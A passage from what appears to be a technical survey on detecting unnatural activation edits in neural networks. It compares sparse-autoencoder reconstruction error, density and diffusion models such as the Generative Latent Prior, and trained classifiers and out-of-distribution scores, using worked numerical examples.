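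The natural error also varies systematically. Engels, Smith and Tegmark (2024), in *Decomposing The Dark Matter of Sparse Autoencoders*, studied SAEs for Gemma 2 and Llama 3.1 models on about 247,000 activations. A linear function of the activation generally predicted between 70 and 95 per cent of the variance in squared error, but much less in the first and last few layers. The full activation predicted the error better than token identity, activation length or the number of active features did, except in the first few layers, where token identity did better. Larger and smaller SAEs mostly had high error on the same tokens. Engels and colleagues left out the first 200 positions of each text because SAEs reconstruct early tokens more easily. A reference set of late tokens would therefore make an edit near the start of a prompt look too natural.

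Reconstruction error depends on an activation's length, which is a particular problem for steering because steering can change that length. If an SAE consistently misses 10 per cent of an activation's squared length, doubling the activation quadruples the squared error, even though its direction is unchanged. A fair comparison uses natural activations of similar length. Another option is to use a linear function to predict the error from the edited activation, then subtract that prediction from the measured error. This is riskier, because the function may extrapolate badly and remove the signal the score should detect.

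Reconstruction error can also make the opposite mistake and miss an unnatural activation, as it did with C. If a steering vector is one of the SAE's own feature directions and the encoder estimates its strength correctly, the SAE can rebuild the steered activation equally well at any strength. Detecting an unnatural strength requires knowing the natural range for each feature.

Suresh and colleagues combine error with the rarity of the active features. Their energy score is

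$$F(x)=\frac{\lVert x-Dz\rVert^2}{s}+\sum_i z_i\log\frac{1-p_i}{p_i},$$

in which $p_i$ is the share of training activations that switch feature $i$ on, and the error is divided by $s$, its median over the SAE's training set. A feature active on one token in 1,000 has a weight of 6.9, so strong steering along it raises the score quickly. A feature active on 90 per cent of tokens has a weight of −2.2, so oversteering along it makes the activation look more natural.

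The energy score was tested on a small GPT-2 model trained only on clean children's stories. It detected stories with typos in 20 per cent of words with an AUROC of 0.82, compared with 0.76 for Mahalanobis distance and 0.57 for entropy. With typos in 80 per cent of words, the AUROCs were 0.999, 0.98 and 0.78 respectively. At the lower typo rate, the energy score and Mahalanobis distance were almost uncorrelated (−0.07), so they may detect different kinds of departure.

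It isn't clear whether the score mostly measures reconstruction error or rarity. Clean stories had an average score of 528, and the activations had 512 coordinates. If $s$ is the median total error, the first term is typically about 1 and rarity supplies nearly all of the score. If $s$ is the median error per coordinate, the first term is typically about 512 and supplies nearly all of the score. Reporting the two terms separately would show which is the case. Another limitation is that the inputs were unusual texts rather than edited hidden states.

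*Beyond Interpretability* (2025) uses SAE reconstruction error to decide when to steer a vision model. Steering with one general-purpose SAE substantially reduced accuracy on some datasets that the SAE reconstructed poorly, such as photographs of aircraft. Skipping steering when the error was high brought accuracy back towards its original level. But this rule measures the error before the edit, so it shows whether the SAE suits the input, not whether the steered activation is realistic. *Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretable Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2026) compares an image's feature pattern with the average pattern for its predicted class instead of using reconstruction error. A similar comparison could detect an edit whose features are individually common but rarely occur together.

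### Are SAE errors unusually harmful?

In *SAE Reconstruction Errors Are (Empirically) Pathological*, Gurnee (2024) asked whether SAE reconstructions disturb a model more than other changes of the same size. He used SAEs for GPT-2 small and two million tokens of text. At one layer at a time, he replaced every activation with its reconstruction and measured the KL divergence between the original and new next-token predictions. For comparison, he replaced each activation with a random point as far from the original activation as the reconstruction was.

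The reconstructions changed the predictions 2.2 to 4.5 times as much as the random points did. Shortening the original activations to the length of their reconstructions had almost no effect, so the cause was the direction of the error. Errors accumulating across tokens didn't explain the gap either, since it remained above a factor of two when only one token's activation was replaced. For many tokens, the reconstruction changed the predictions about as much as a typical random point did, but for many others it changed them far more.

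Gurnee suggested that the random baseline might be too mild. If activations occupy 500 of 1,000 dimensions and the other 500 mostly don't affect the model's output, a random change puts about half its squared length into those other 500. A reader offered a more favourable interpretation, in which SAE errors do more damage because they lie along directions the model uses. Gurnee replied that this would make nearly every reconstruction unusually harmful, which he did not see in his token-by-token results.

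Lee and Heimersheim (2024), in *Investigating Sensitive Directions in GPT-2*, confirmed the original gap and then tried better baselines. They moved each activation along the difference between two other real activations, or between two random vectors with the mean and covariance of natural activations. These changes generally disturbed the predictions about as much as SAE errors of the same size, though the match varied considerably between layers. Engels and colleagues slightly overstate this result when they describe the effect as having disappeared. Most of the gap came from comparing SAE errors with changes that did not account for the shape of the distribution of natural activations.

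Lee and Heimersheim also examined SAEs trained to preserve the model's output instead of the activation. These SAEs generally have large reconstruction errors but have little effect on the model's predictions. The size of an error is therefore a poor guide to its effect, even among SAEs for the same layer.

### Synthetic activations built from SAE features

If natural activations are sums of a few features, perhaps any sum of plausible features is realistic. Giglemiani, Petrova and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating Synthetic Activations composed of SAE Latents in GPT-2*, tested this at an early layer of GPT-2 small, using the last token of ten-token prompts. They encoded a real activation, replaced its active features while keeping their strengths, and decoded the result. The replacements came from three recipes:

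- **Random:** choose any features.
- **Baseline:** replace each feature with one that is active about equally often.
- **Structured:** choose a new strongest feature that is active about as often as the old one. Then choose the others so that their cosine similarities to it match those in the real activation.

The researchers measured sensitivity by moving a real activation towards each kind of target in steps of length 0.5 and recording the step at which the final-layer activation changed fastest. The last column gives the Kolmogorov–Smirnov (KS) statistic, the largest gap between two cumulative distributions, so lower values mean a closer match to real targets.

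| Target | Mean step of fastest change | KS distance from real targets |
|---|---|---|
| Real activation | 41.1 | 0 |
| Structured | 43.5 | 0.11 |
| Baseline | 49.6 | 0.28 |
| Random features | 51.3 | 0.39 |
| Gaussian with natural mean and covariance | 52.5 | 0.45 |

The structured recipe seems to come close to real activations, but part of its advantage is that its targets lie nearer to the starting point. When Giglemiani and colleagues instead divided the whole distance to each target into 100 equal steps, the KS distances were 0.22 for structured targets, 0.27 for the baseline and 0.19 for random features. They rank random features last here, but by these figures random features rank first. The evidence that structure matters is therefore weaker than it appears from the table.

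A different test separated real from synthetic activations more clearly. Small changes to a real activation have little effect on the final layer, so each real activation sits on a plateau. The researchers started from each kind of activation, moved towards a random point and recorded when the final layer had changed by a fixed amount. Real activations had the flattest plateaus. The plateaus around structured activations were about as flat as those around Gaussian points, and those around baseline activations were less flat.

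The main reason was the choice of features rather than SAE error. Plain reconstructions of real activations also had plateaus, and as targets in the fixed-step test they had a KS distance of only 0.02. The SAE's decoder can produce every synthetic activation exactly, so the reconstruction error could be low if the encoder recovers the right features. Low error, a normal number of active features and ordinary feature strengths, even together, do not show that an activation is realistic. The study covers one layer of one small model, and its recipes for synthetic activations did not account for which features occur together in real text.

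### Checking a reconstruction score

Before using a reconstruction score on edits, a researcher can test it on held-out natural activations that have been made unnatural in known ways. For one test set, the researcher can swap principal-component coordinates between activations to make unnatural combinations like B. For a second, they can move activations increasingly far along a leading component, like C, and for a third, they can average activations from different clusters. Each set needs its own AUROC, because pooling them could hide complete failure on one. For an autoencoder, Bouman and Heskes also recommend searching for codes that decode to unnatural points with low error.

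The natural activations in these tests should match the perturbed ones in length, token position and, where possible, token. If steering has made an activation longer than any natural one, it has no match, so length and direction need separate scores.

Repeating the test with several bottleneck sizes shows how much the result depends on that choice. With PCA, it also helps identify which components the excess error comes from. The squared error with 50 components minus the squared error with 500 equals the activation's squared distance from the mean along components 51 to 500. If an edited activation has an unusually high error at 50 but not at 500, the excess comes from those components. Autoencoders don't allow such an exact breakdown, and each size needs several training runs because the regions they wrongly reconstruct can change with the random seed.

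## Density models and diffusion models of activations

Reconstruction error fails when a compressor happens to rebuild points unlike anything in its training data. A density model has less freedom to make this mistake. It assigns a density $p(x)$ to every point $x$, and because the density must integrate to 1 over the whole space, raising it in one region lowers it elsewhere. Training raises the density around the reference activations, and the score is the negative log-density:

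$$s(x) = -\log p(x).$$

For a Gaussian model, the negative log-density is half the squared Mahalanobis distance plus a constant. In the running example, the log-density is below its peak by 0.53 for A, 10 for B and 13.2 for C, so both bad edits stand out. More flexible models do not assume that natural activations form a single ellipsoid.

### Kernel density estimates and Gaussian mixtures

A kernel density estimate places a Gaussian bump on each of the $n$ reference activations and averages the bumps:

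$$\hat p(x) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \frac{1}{(2\pi b^2)^{D/2}} \exp\!\left(-\frac{\lVert x-x_i\rVert^2}{2b^2}\right).$$

The bandwidth $b$ sets the width of the bumps, and in thousands of dimensions no choice works well. Scott's rule, a common default, sets $b$ to $n^{-1/(D+4)}$ standard deviations. With a million activations, that is 0.1 in two dimensions but 0.997 in 4,096, so even a large sample barely sharpens the estimate. These bumps are also too narrow to overlap usefully. In the earlier distance-concentration example, the nearest of a million activations is about 86 away, and an activation one unit further away contributes more than $10^{37}$ times less. The score then depends almost entirely on the nearest neighbour. With a very large $b$, all the bumps contribute about equally and the score becomes distance from the mean.

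Järve, Haavel and Kull (2025), in *Probability Density from Latent Diffusion Models for Out-of-Distribution Detection*, fitted several density models to 512-dimensional activations from image classifiers. They used three sets of familiar images and tested how well each model separated them from foreign images, some similar and some very different. The kernel density estimate had AUROCs between 0.51 and 0.61, while nearest-neighbour distance had AUROCs between 0.80 and 0.93 on the same networks. This gap is odd if a kernel estimate with a narrow kernel amounts to a nearest-neighbour score. One possible reason is that the nearest-neighbour method first divides each activation by its length, which made a large difference in the earlier tests of that method.

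A Gaussian mixture replaces the many bumps with a few fitted ones, each with its own weight, mean and covariance. It can find clusters without labels. In the two-cluster example, the correct mixture puts the log-density at the midpoint $(0,0)$ about 8.3 below its peak, whereas a single Gaussian has its peak there. But each component needs its own covariance matrix, and a full one in 4,096 dimensions contains 8.4 million separate numbers. Järve and colleagues used diagonal covariances instead, which ignore correlations within a component.

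In Järve and colleagues' tests, mixtures of 20 to 50 Gaussians had AUROCs between 0.63 and 0.75, and a single diagonal Gaussian did better in five of the six comparisons. This doesn't fit their conclusion that better density estimators generally detect foreign data better, since a mixture can represent everything a single Gaussian can.

### Densities from flows and diffusion models

A normalising flow is an invertible neural network $f$ that turns natural activations into samples from a standard Gaussian. Its density follows from the change-of-variables formula:

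$$\log p(x) = \log p_z\big(f(x)\big) + \log\left|\det \frac{\partial f}{\partial x}\right|.$$

The first term measures how likely the transformed point is under the Gaussian $p_z$. The second measures how much $f$ expands the space around $x$. Whitening, the simplest example, expands space by the same amount everywhere, so the second term is constant and the formula gives the Gaussian density again. A flow made of neural networks can also bend space, so it can fit activations that form a loop or separate clusters.

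A diffusion model learns to remove noise from data, which also determines a density. The trained network defines a smooth path from any activation $x$ to a noise vector $x_1$, with velocity $v$ at each time $t$. The log-density is

$$\log p(x) = \log p_1(x_1) + \int_0^1 \nabla\!\cdot v(x_t,t)\,dt,$$

where $p_1$ is the Gaussian density of the noise and the divergence $\nabla\!\cdot v$ measures how fast nearby points spread apart. An exact divergence would need a separate derivative for each of the 4,096 coordinates at every step, so in practice researchers estimate it with random vectors.

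All these densities depend on the coordinates, as Järve and colleagues stress. For example, a standard normal variable $x$ has density 0.40 at $x = 0$ and 0.24 at $x = -1$. If we record $e^x$ instead, the density at the point where $x = 0$ is still 0.40, but where $x = -1$ it is 0.66, so the ranking reverses. Standardising the coordinates preserves the ranking because it stretches space equally everywhere, whereas dividing each activation by its length does not preserve it. Anyone reporting a density score should therefore say how they transformed the activations.

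### High density is not the same as typical

In a standard Gaussian with 4,096 dimensions, the density is highest at the origin, but samples almost never land near it. The density at distance $r$ falls as $e^{-r^2/2}$, while the volume at that distance grows as $r^{4095}$. Their product peaks at about $r = 64$, and fewer than one sample in 100 million lies within 60 of the origin. The log-density of a typical sample is about 2,048 lower than at the origin, so the origin gets the best density score despite being unlike any sample. In information theory, the typical set is the set of points whose log-density is close to the average.

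Density models can miss edits that remove information, because these edits can raise an activation's density. Replacing an activation with the mean of the reference set gives it the highest density a Gaussian model can assign. An edit that keeps the mean but halves the variance in every direction raises the log-density by 1,024 on average. Mahalanobis distance can also miss these edits if the user flags only high values.

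Density models of images can also assign higher likelihood to unfamiliar data than to the kind of data they were trained on. *Do Deep Generative Models Know What They Don't Know?* (Nalisnick, Matsukawa and colleagues, 2018) trained a flow called Glow on CIFAR-10 photographs and measured likelihood in bits per dimension, where lower values mean higher likelihood. Unseen CIFAR-10 photographs averaged 3.46 bits, while images of house numbers averaged 2.39. Over 3,072 pixel values, this difference makes the model's density about $2^{3300}$ times as high for a house number as for a CIFAR-10 photograph. A Glow model trained on pictures of clothing likewise assigned higher likelihood to handwritten digits (1.83 bits) than to clothing (2.96 bits). Two other kinds of generative model showed the same failures. However, a model trained on house numbers did not assign higher likelihood to CIFAR-10 photographs.

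Most of Glow's error came from the expansion term in the change-of-variables formula, and the Gaussian term alone was slightly lower for the house numbers than for the photographs. Yet a version of Glow with constant expansion still assigned higher likelihood to the house numbers. For such models, the researchers attribute the gap to the means and variances of the two datasets and the curvature of the model's density.

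In response to these failures, Nalisnick, Matsukawa and colleagues (2019), in *Detecting Out-of-Distribution Inputs to Deep Generative Models Using Typicality*, proposed testing whether log-density is close to its usual value instead of whether it is high. For a batch of $M$ points, the statistic is

$$\hat\epsilon = \left|\frac{1}{M}\sum_{m=1}^{M} -\log p(x_m) \;-\; H\right|,$$

where $H$ is the average of $-\log p$ over the training data. The cut-off comes from computing $\hat\epsilon$ on many random batches of held-out natural data. The test detected several of the foreign datasets that plain likelihood had missed, but for the same pair of datasets its success varied drastically between generative models.

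For a single activation under a standard Gaussian, $\hat\epsilon$ is $\tfrac12\lvert D - d^2\rvert$, where $d$ is the Mahalanobis distance. The mean activation has $\hat\epsilon = 2{,}048$, about 45 times the standard deviation of $d^2/2$ among natural activations, so the test flags it. But the test reduces each activation to one number, so it can miss unnatural activations. For example, an activation that lies 64 standard deviations out along one component and exactly at the mean along the other 4,095 has a $d^2$ of 4,096, the natural average. Its $\hat\epsilon$ is therefore 0, and the test rates it as perfectly typical.

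Testing a batch can reduce the dilution described earlier. Averaging the score over 100 independently chosen activations shrinks its natural variation tenfold, so a ten-standard-deviation shift along one component becomes obvious. However, a batch result describes the editing method rather than any single edit, and a batch can pass because activations with too high a density cancel out others with too low a density.

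### Likelihood ratios

Another response is to subtract whatever makes all inputs of a certain kind look likely. Ren, Liu and colleagues (2019), in *Likelihood Ratios for Out-of-Distribution Detection*, trained a generative model on DNA from known bacteria and tried to recognise DNA from unknown ones. Plain likelihood had an AUROC of 0.63, because it depended heavily on the proportion of the letters G and C in a sequence. They then trained a second, background model on sequences with some letters randomly replaced. This corrupts meaningful patterns but mostly preserves general statistics. The score is the log-likelihood ratio

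$$\mathrm{LLR}(x) = \log p_\theta(x) - \log p_{\theta_0}(x),$$

where $\theta_0$ denotes the background model and a low value suggests foreign data. For pictures of clothing against handwritten digits, the ratio raised the AUROC from about 0.09 to over 0.99.

Which errors the ratio can detect depends on the background model. For activations, a natural choice is the coordinate shuffling described earlier. In the running example, this makes the background model a round Gaussian with variance 1. Ignoring a constant, the ratio is 0.5 for A, −9 for B and 11.8 for C. The ratio detects B, but it rates C as more natural than A because C is even less likely under the background model than under the main one.

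Three later papers describe this dependence in other ways. *Falsehoods that ML researchers believe about OOD detection* (2022) interprets several such corrections as tests against a stand-in for the foreign data. *Resultant* (2024) shows that a ratio isn't guaranteed to outperform plain likelihood, but helps when the background model assigns higher likelihood to foreign data than to familiar data. *Input complexity and out-of-distribution detection with likelihood-based generative models* (2019) argues that the background model needs extra training and two settings to tune, and corrects for the complexity of each input instead. Unlike these researchers, someone studying edits doesn't need to guess what the foreign data look like, because they can produce as many edited activations as they like.

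### Density scores on activations

Density models seem to work better on activations than on pixels. Ding, Aleksandrauskas and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Likelihood-Based Out-of-Distribution Detection by Modeling Representations*, trained one diffusion model on CIFAR-10 pixels and another on a classifier's activations for the same images. The pixel model assigned higher likelihood to images of house numbers than to CIFAR-10 images, whereas the activation model correctly ranked the house numbers as less likely.

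The advantage over simpler scores depends on the network. The table shows the paper's average AUROCs for distinguishing ImageNet photographs from four out-of-distribution collections. None of the scores compared uses class labels.

| Network | Diffusion likelihood | Nearest neighbours | PCA residual |
|---|---|---|---|
| ViT | 0.95 | 0.93 | 0.93 |
| Swin | 0.92 | 0.92 | 0.93 |
| DeiT | 0.83 | 0.86 | 0.84 |
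| RepVGG | 0.82 | 0.88 | 0.84 |
| ResNet50d | 0.83 | 0.90 | 0.87 |
| BiT | 0.82 | 0.85 | 0.84 |

Diffusion likelihood was best only on ViT. Ding and colleagues suggest that it may have done worse on the last three networks because their activations are larger (2,048 or 2,560 coordinates) and may need a more powerful diffusion model. If so, language models whose activations have 4,096 coordinates would be harder still. On one network, they varied the size and training of the diffusion model and found that diffusion models with better likelihood on natural activations detected foreign images better.

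Järve and colleagues had less consistent results. Their diffusion likelihood reached 0.87 and 0.92 on the two CIFAR-10 comparisons but only 0.52 and 0.64 with 200 ImageNet classes, lower than the single diagonal Gaussian scored. They suspect that the diffusion model was too small to represent so many classes.

A score based on denoising loss was more consistent, with AUROCs between 0.77 and 0.90 in all six comparisons. But this score also uses class labels. It computes the loss separately for the classifier's five most likely classes and measures how clearly one class gives the lowest loss, so its results are not evidence that the ordinary denoising loss works as well. As with the other scores, both studies tested unusual images and no edited activations.

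### The Generative Latent Prior

The Generative Latent Prior (GLP) of Luo and colleagues is a diffusion model trained on one billion activations from the middle layer of Llama 1B or Llama 8B. The GLP for Llama 8B has 3.4 billion parameters. Each GLP models every token's activation separately and receives no information about the text or the concepts present, so it learns the overall distribution of natural activations.

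Training uses an objective called flow matching:

1. Standardise a natural activation to get $z_0$, and draw a Gaussian noise vector $\varepsilon$ and a random time $t$ between 0 and 1.
2. Mix them: $z_t = (1-t)z_0 + t\varepsilon$.
3. Train the network $\hat u$ to predict the direction from activation to noise by minimising

$$\big\lVert \hat u(z_t,t) - (\varepsilon - z_0)\big\rVert^2.$$

The network receives only $z_t$ and $t$, which don't determine which activation and noise produced the mixture. Its best prediction is the average of $\varepsilon - z_0$ over all the pairs that could have produced $z_t$, and this average depends on where natural activations are common. To generate a new activation, the model starts from pure noise at $t=1$ and follows the predicted direction backwards in small steps until $t=0$.

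Luo and colleagues compared 50,000 generated activations with real ones using Fréchet distance, where lower is better:

| | Llama 1B | Llama 8B |
|---|---|---|
| Real activations against other real ones | 0.22 | 2.60 |
| Generated by the GLP | 0.53 | 5.93 |
| SAE reconstructions | 1.99 | 6.91 |

SAE reconstructions had an easier task because they start from real activations, whereas the GLP starts from noise. On Llama 1B, the GLP's Fréchet distance was far closer to the floor set by sampling error. On Llama 8B, it was more than twice the floor and only modestly lower than the SAE's. The researchers call the generated activations nearly indistinguishable from real ones, but that description fits their plot of the first two principal components better than it fits the Fréchet distances. SAE reconstructions look about as realistic in the same kind of plot.

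The GLP for Llama 1B improved steadily with size, from a Fréchet distance of 0.68 at 0.5 billion parameters to the 0.53 in the table at 3.3 billion. Its training loss approached an estimated minimum of 0.52, and halving the gap between the loss and that minimum took about 60 times as much computation. A single GLP covering all 16 layers had a distance of 0.66 at the middle layer, compared with 0.55 for a model trained on that layer alone. One model could therefore be used for edits at many layers, with some loss of accuracy.

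*Steering Large Reasoning Models towards Concise Reasoning via Flow Matching* (2026) reports that massive activations prevented a flow model from learning useful structure and pushed steered activations towards infinity.

### Repairing a steered activation

The GLP's main use so far is to repair activations after steering. The procedure standardises the steered activation, mixes it with an equal weight of noise ($t = 0.5$) and denoises it in 20 steps. The noise hides fine details, and the model replaces them with ones found in natural activations.

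Repairing unedited activations should have little effect on the language model's predictions. Luo and colleagues replaced nearly every activation in 2,048 short texts with its noised and denoised version. This raised Llama 8B's prediction loss by 0.051, while SAE reconstructions raised it by 0.198. On the instruction-tuned version of Llama 8B, the same GLP raised the loss by 0.086, compared with 0.222 for SAE reconstructions.

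The researchers then tested the repair on steering along 500 SAE features, towards three personas (evil, sycophantic and prone to hallucination) and towards positive sentiment. They measured the strength of the intended concept with language-model judges or specialised classifiers, and fluency with judges or the model's own likelihood. Over a range of steering strengths, repair gave more fluent text at the same concept strength, or a stronger concept at the same fluency. It helped most when the steering vector was at least as long as an average activation.

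With the evil persona, unrepaired steering at a multiplier of 2 and repaired steering at a multiplier of 3 both scored 34 out of 100 for fluency. Repair therefore allowed a larger push at the same fluency, but the text was still poor at this strength. For sentiment, the corresponding multipliers were 1.2 and 1.6. A larger multiplier doesn't necessarily mean a stronger effect, since the repair may undo part of the push, so the comparison at equal fluency is better evidence.

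The running example shows what the repair can and can't correct. An ideal GLP for a Gaussian has an exact solution. At $t=0.5$, it adds noise to the activation and multiplies its coordinate along each principal component by

$$\sqrt{\frac{\lambda}{\lambda+1}},$$

where $\lambda$ is the natural variance along that component. On average, B moves from $(1,-1)$ to $(0.30,-0.30)$, and its mean $d^2$ falls from 20 to 3.1. But this also undoes most of the intended change, which was to raise one concept and hold the other low. C moves only from $(5,5)$ to $(4.05,4.05)$, and its mean $d^2$ is still 18.5. The model preserves most of the coordinate along the diagonal because natural activations vary a lot in that direction. Starting from $t = 0.9$ would bring C to $(0.76,0.76)$, but it would also shrink the good edit A from $(1,1)$ to $(0.15,0.15)$.

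Luo and colleagues compare the repair with unrepaired steering but not with a simpler correction, such as the Gaussian formula above or a limit on length, so it is unclear how much of the improvement requires a diffusion model. GLPs trained with more computation gave better steering results, and these results closely tracked the training loss, which is some evidence that the learned details matter.

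### Three ways to score one activation

A GLP could score an edited activation by its log-density, denoising loss or correction size. The log-density comes from following the path from the activation to noise and adding up the divergence. The denoising loss is the training loss for that activation, averaged over many noise vectors. The correction size is the distance between the activation and its repaired version. The table gives each score for the ideal Gaussian model in the running example, using $t=0.5$ for the loss and the correction. The correction in the table is the distance from the activation to the average of its repaired versions over many noise vectors, and its natural value is a root mean square.

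| Score | A | B | C | Mean (0, 0) | Natural average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fall in log-density from the peak | 0.53 | 10 | 13.2 | 0 | 1.0 |
| Denoising loss | 2.7 | 8.4 | 25.5 | 1.8 | 3.0 |
| Correction size | 0.27 | 0.99 | 1.35 | 0 | 0.34 |

All three scores detect B and C and give the mean their best possible value. The problem with high density therefore affects the denoising loss and the correction size too, and each score needs a lower cut-off as well as an upper one. The results for C assume that the network extrapolates as the Gaussian formula does. A trained network has seen almost no examples that far out, so it could respond very differently there.

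The last two scores are also noisy. With a single noise vector, the root-mean-square correction is 0.93 for natural activations and 1.31 for B, so the two overlap heavily. Using the same noise vectors before and after the edit makes the comparison more precise. But each denoising step for Llama 8B runs a network with 3.4 billion parameters, which takes about as much compute as an exact nearest-neighbour search through a million activations.

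Researchers in other fields already use two of these scores. *Diffuse to Detect* (2026) screens computer chips by averaging the denoising loss over a fixed set of middle noise levels. It skips slow sample generation, so it is fast enough for production. *PsyDrift* (2026) trains a diffusion model on codes from healthy people. It then adds noise to each new person's code up to step 100 of 300, denoises it, and uses the size of the correction to look for signs of autism. Both methods score codes that an encoder computed from real measurements.

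Luo and colleagues suggest only as future work that high denoising loss might flag unusual activations in language models. Their experiments don't score individual edited activations by likelihood, denoising loss or correction size. Moving activations towards the GLP's distribution made the output more fluent, which is indirect evidence that the GLP has learned something relevant to damage. This improvement doesn't establish whether the activations with the highest scores would have produced the worst text. Later research has extended the approach to steering, including *UniSteer* (2026), which uses flow matching guided by a text description.

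## Trained detectors and comparisons of whole distributions

All the scores so far are fitted to natural activations alone. A researcher who can make edits at will can also train a classifier to distinguish edited activations from natural ones. The classifier gives each activation a score, and its accuracy shows whether the two sets differ.

### The classifier test

Lopez-Paz and Oquab (2016), in *Revisiting Classifier Two-Sample Tests*, describe the procedure in five steps:

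1. Label the natural activations 0 and an equal number of edited ones 1.
2. Shuffle them and split them into a training set and a test set.
3. Train a classifier whose output estimates the probability that an activation has label 1.
4. Measure its accuracy on the $n$ test activations.
5. Compare the accuracy with chance. If both sets come from the same distribution, accuracy is approximately normal with mean $\tfrac12$ and variance $1/(4n)$.

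With 1,000 test activations, an accuracy above 52.6 per cent is significant at the 5 per cent level. If the classifier's true accuracy is 55 per cent, the test detects the difference about 94 per cent of the time with 1,000 activations, but only about 26 per cent of the time with 100.

The test set must be separate because accuracy on the training data is over-optimistic, as *Classification accuracy as a proxy for two sample testing* (2016) points out. In 4,096 dimensions, a linear classifier can usually separate 4,000 training activations perfectly even if their labels are random. However, *Two-sample test based on Self-Organizing Maps* (2022) describes the method as unsuitable for small datasets because, after splitting the data, only part of the sample contributes to the accuracy figure. An edited activation and its original should go on the same side of the split, since they are nearly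 duplicates.

The main advantage of training is that the classifier can learn which direction matters. Full Mahalanobis distance detected a ten-standard-deviation shift along one of 4,096 components only about 30 per cent of the time. A classifier that has found that component separates the edited states from the natural ones almost perfectly.

However, an edit can be detectable and still produce natural activations. In the two-cluster example, suppose an edit moves every activation into the high cluster and reproduces that cluster exactly. Half the natural activations are in the low cluster, so a classifier that labels everything in the high cluster "edited" is right 75 per cent of the time. Comparing the edited activations only with natural ones from the high cluster lowers the accuracy to 50 per cent, which is chance.

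### Failure on new kinds of edit

A trained detector may detect only the kinds of edits it was trained on. Suppose we train a linear detector on edits that add one steering vector and test it on edits that add another, $v$. Let $\lVert v\rVert$ be the length of $v$ and $\theta$ the angle between the two vectors, both in whitened coordinates. The detector separates edited from natural activations by $\lVert v\rVert\cos\theta$ standard deviations, while one trained on $v$ would separate them by $\lVert v\rVert$. If $\lVert v\rVert = 3$, a detector trained on $v$ has an AUROC of 0.98, while the one trained on the other vector has an AUROC of 0.74 when $\cos\theta$ is 0.3 and 0.5 when the vectors are perpendicular.

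Lee and Kang (2026), in *Dataset Identity, Not Novelty*, derived this loss, $\lVert v\rVert(1-\cos\theta)$, for detectors of unfamiliar images, where $v$ is the average shift that a foreign dataset causes. The formula assumes that the shift leaves the covariance unchanged, which is exactly true of adding a fixed steering vector. On networks trained on CIFAR-100, a linear detector had an AUROC of 0.945 when its training data included other images from the foreign dataset used in the test. Withholding that whole dataset from training lowered the AUROC to 0.747, below the 0.808 of a score that needed no foreign examples. On ImageNet networks, the three figures were 0.989, 0.917 and 0.891, so the training still helped a little there. For edits, the equivalent check is to withhold an entire editing method from training, since testing on new edits made by a familiar method would hide the loss.

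Fonseca Rivera and Africa (2025), in *Steering Awareness*, found similar failures with steering vectors. They fine-tuned seven language models to report whether someone had added a steering vector to their activations. The best model detected 95.5 per cent of vectors for concepts absent from its training, with no false alarms. They then tested one of the models, Gemma 2 9B, on vectors of the same length computed in different ways. It detected 89 per cent of mean-difference vectors, the kind used in training, and 91 per cent of vectors from logistic-regression probes, which point in similar directions. But it detected only 1 per cent of vectors from the first principal component. It detected no random vectors, partly because its training data included such vectors as examples to ignore. Fine-tuning also changed the network under study, and Gemma's score on a test of school mathematics fell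 from 83 to 13 per cent, damage that a separate classifier avoids.

Training a detector on random directions may not make it general. *The Geometry of Harmfulness in LLMs through Subconcept Probing* (2025) reports that linear probes could distinguish randomly steered activations from unsteered ones in Llama-3.1-8B, even though the steering preserved their length, and that accuracy rose with steering strength. Random shifts in opposite directions cancel on average, so the probes may have relied on a side effect of restoring the length, which shrinks the original activation. For example, adding a perpendicular vector as long as the activation and then restoring the original length leaves only 71 per cent of the original activation. A probe that detects this shrinkage may not detect an edit that adds a concept and leaves the rest alone.

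A classifier with an extra "none of these" class has the same weakness. In *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions*, Li, Lu and colleagues (2025) trained a network to recognise keyboards and porcupines, with cups and skyscrapers as examples of the extra class. The network put bottles and cans in the extra class, but did badly on hamsters and mice. The researchers also used trained linear classifiers as a benchmark for other scores, and they are useful in the same way for edits. If the classifier separates two sets of activations well and Mahalanobis distance doesn't, the activations contain information that the distance fails to use.

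### Scores from the network's own outputs

Another approach is to run the downstream layers and check how confident the network is. Let $\ell_c$ be the logits, the numbers that the network converts into probabilities for each possible answer $c$. Two common scores, written so that higher means less realistic, are

$$s_{\text{softmax}} = 1-\max_c \frac{e^{\ell_c}}{\sum_j e^{\ell_j}},\qquad s_{\text{energy}} = -\log\sum_j e^{\ell_j}.$$

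The softmax score is high when no answer has a high probability. The energy score is high when all the logits are low. Adding the same number to every logit changes the energy but not the softmax probabilities.

In the running example, suppose the network chooses between two answers with logits $h_1+h_2$ and $-(h_1+h_2)$, where $h_1$ and $h_2$ are the two concepts.

| Score | A = (1, 1) | B = (1, −1) | C = (5, 5) | Mean (0, 0) |
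|---|---|---|---|---|
| Softmax | 0.018 | 0.5 | 0.000000002 | 0.5 |
| Energy | −2.0 | −0.7 | −10.0 | −0.7 |

C ranks as the most realistic of the four on both scores, because oversteering makes the network extremely confident. B gets a high score, but so does the mean, which is an ordinary natural activation on which the network is undecided. If the logits depended only on the first concept, B would score the same as A.

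Li and colleagues found that such failures are common with unfamiliar images. With the cut-off set to accept 95 per cent of familiar images, detectors based on the models' outputs also accepted more than 60 per cent of unfamiliar ones, on average across 14 image models. Familiar images that showed several objects, however, often produced uncertain outputs. Many natural inputs to language models do the same, because a sentence can often continue in dozens of ways.

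DAS and probe-guided editing both optimise for a chosen result, and a successful edit often makes the network confident in the intended answer. A low softmax score may therefore show only that the edit worked.

### How rankings change between datasets

No detector works best everywhere. *Level, Sharpness, and Corpus* (De la Jara, Rodriguez-Opazo and colleagues, 2026) compares seven detectors on 17 familiar datasets, using models that match images to written class names. The table shows AUROCs for three of the detectors on one such model.

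| Score | ImageNet | CIFAR-100 | MNIST (handwritten digits) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Softmax | 0.819 | 0.766 | 0.935 |
| Energy | 0.427 | 0.644 | 0.903 |
| Mahalanobis | 0.621 | 0.909 | 0.999 |

Softmax did better than Mahalanobis distance and energy on ImageNet, but Mahalanobis distance was the best of the three on the other two datasets. Energy ranked ImageNet images the wrong way round. Each of the seven detectors accepted more than 80 per cent of foreign images on at least one dataset, and the best detector also varied with the model.

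De la Jara and colleagues trace these reversals to two kinds of evidence, how strongly an image matches its best class and how far that class stands out from the others, of which softmax uses only the second. They convert several scores to percentiles among familiar images and judge each image by its most unusual percentile. This lowered the average false-positive rate of Mahalanobis distance from 40.0 to 21.7 per cent. The same rule could combine separate scores for an edited activation's length, direction and distance from its neighbours, with a new cut-off for the combined score.

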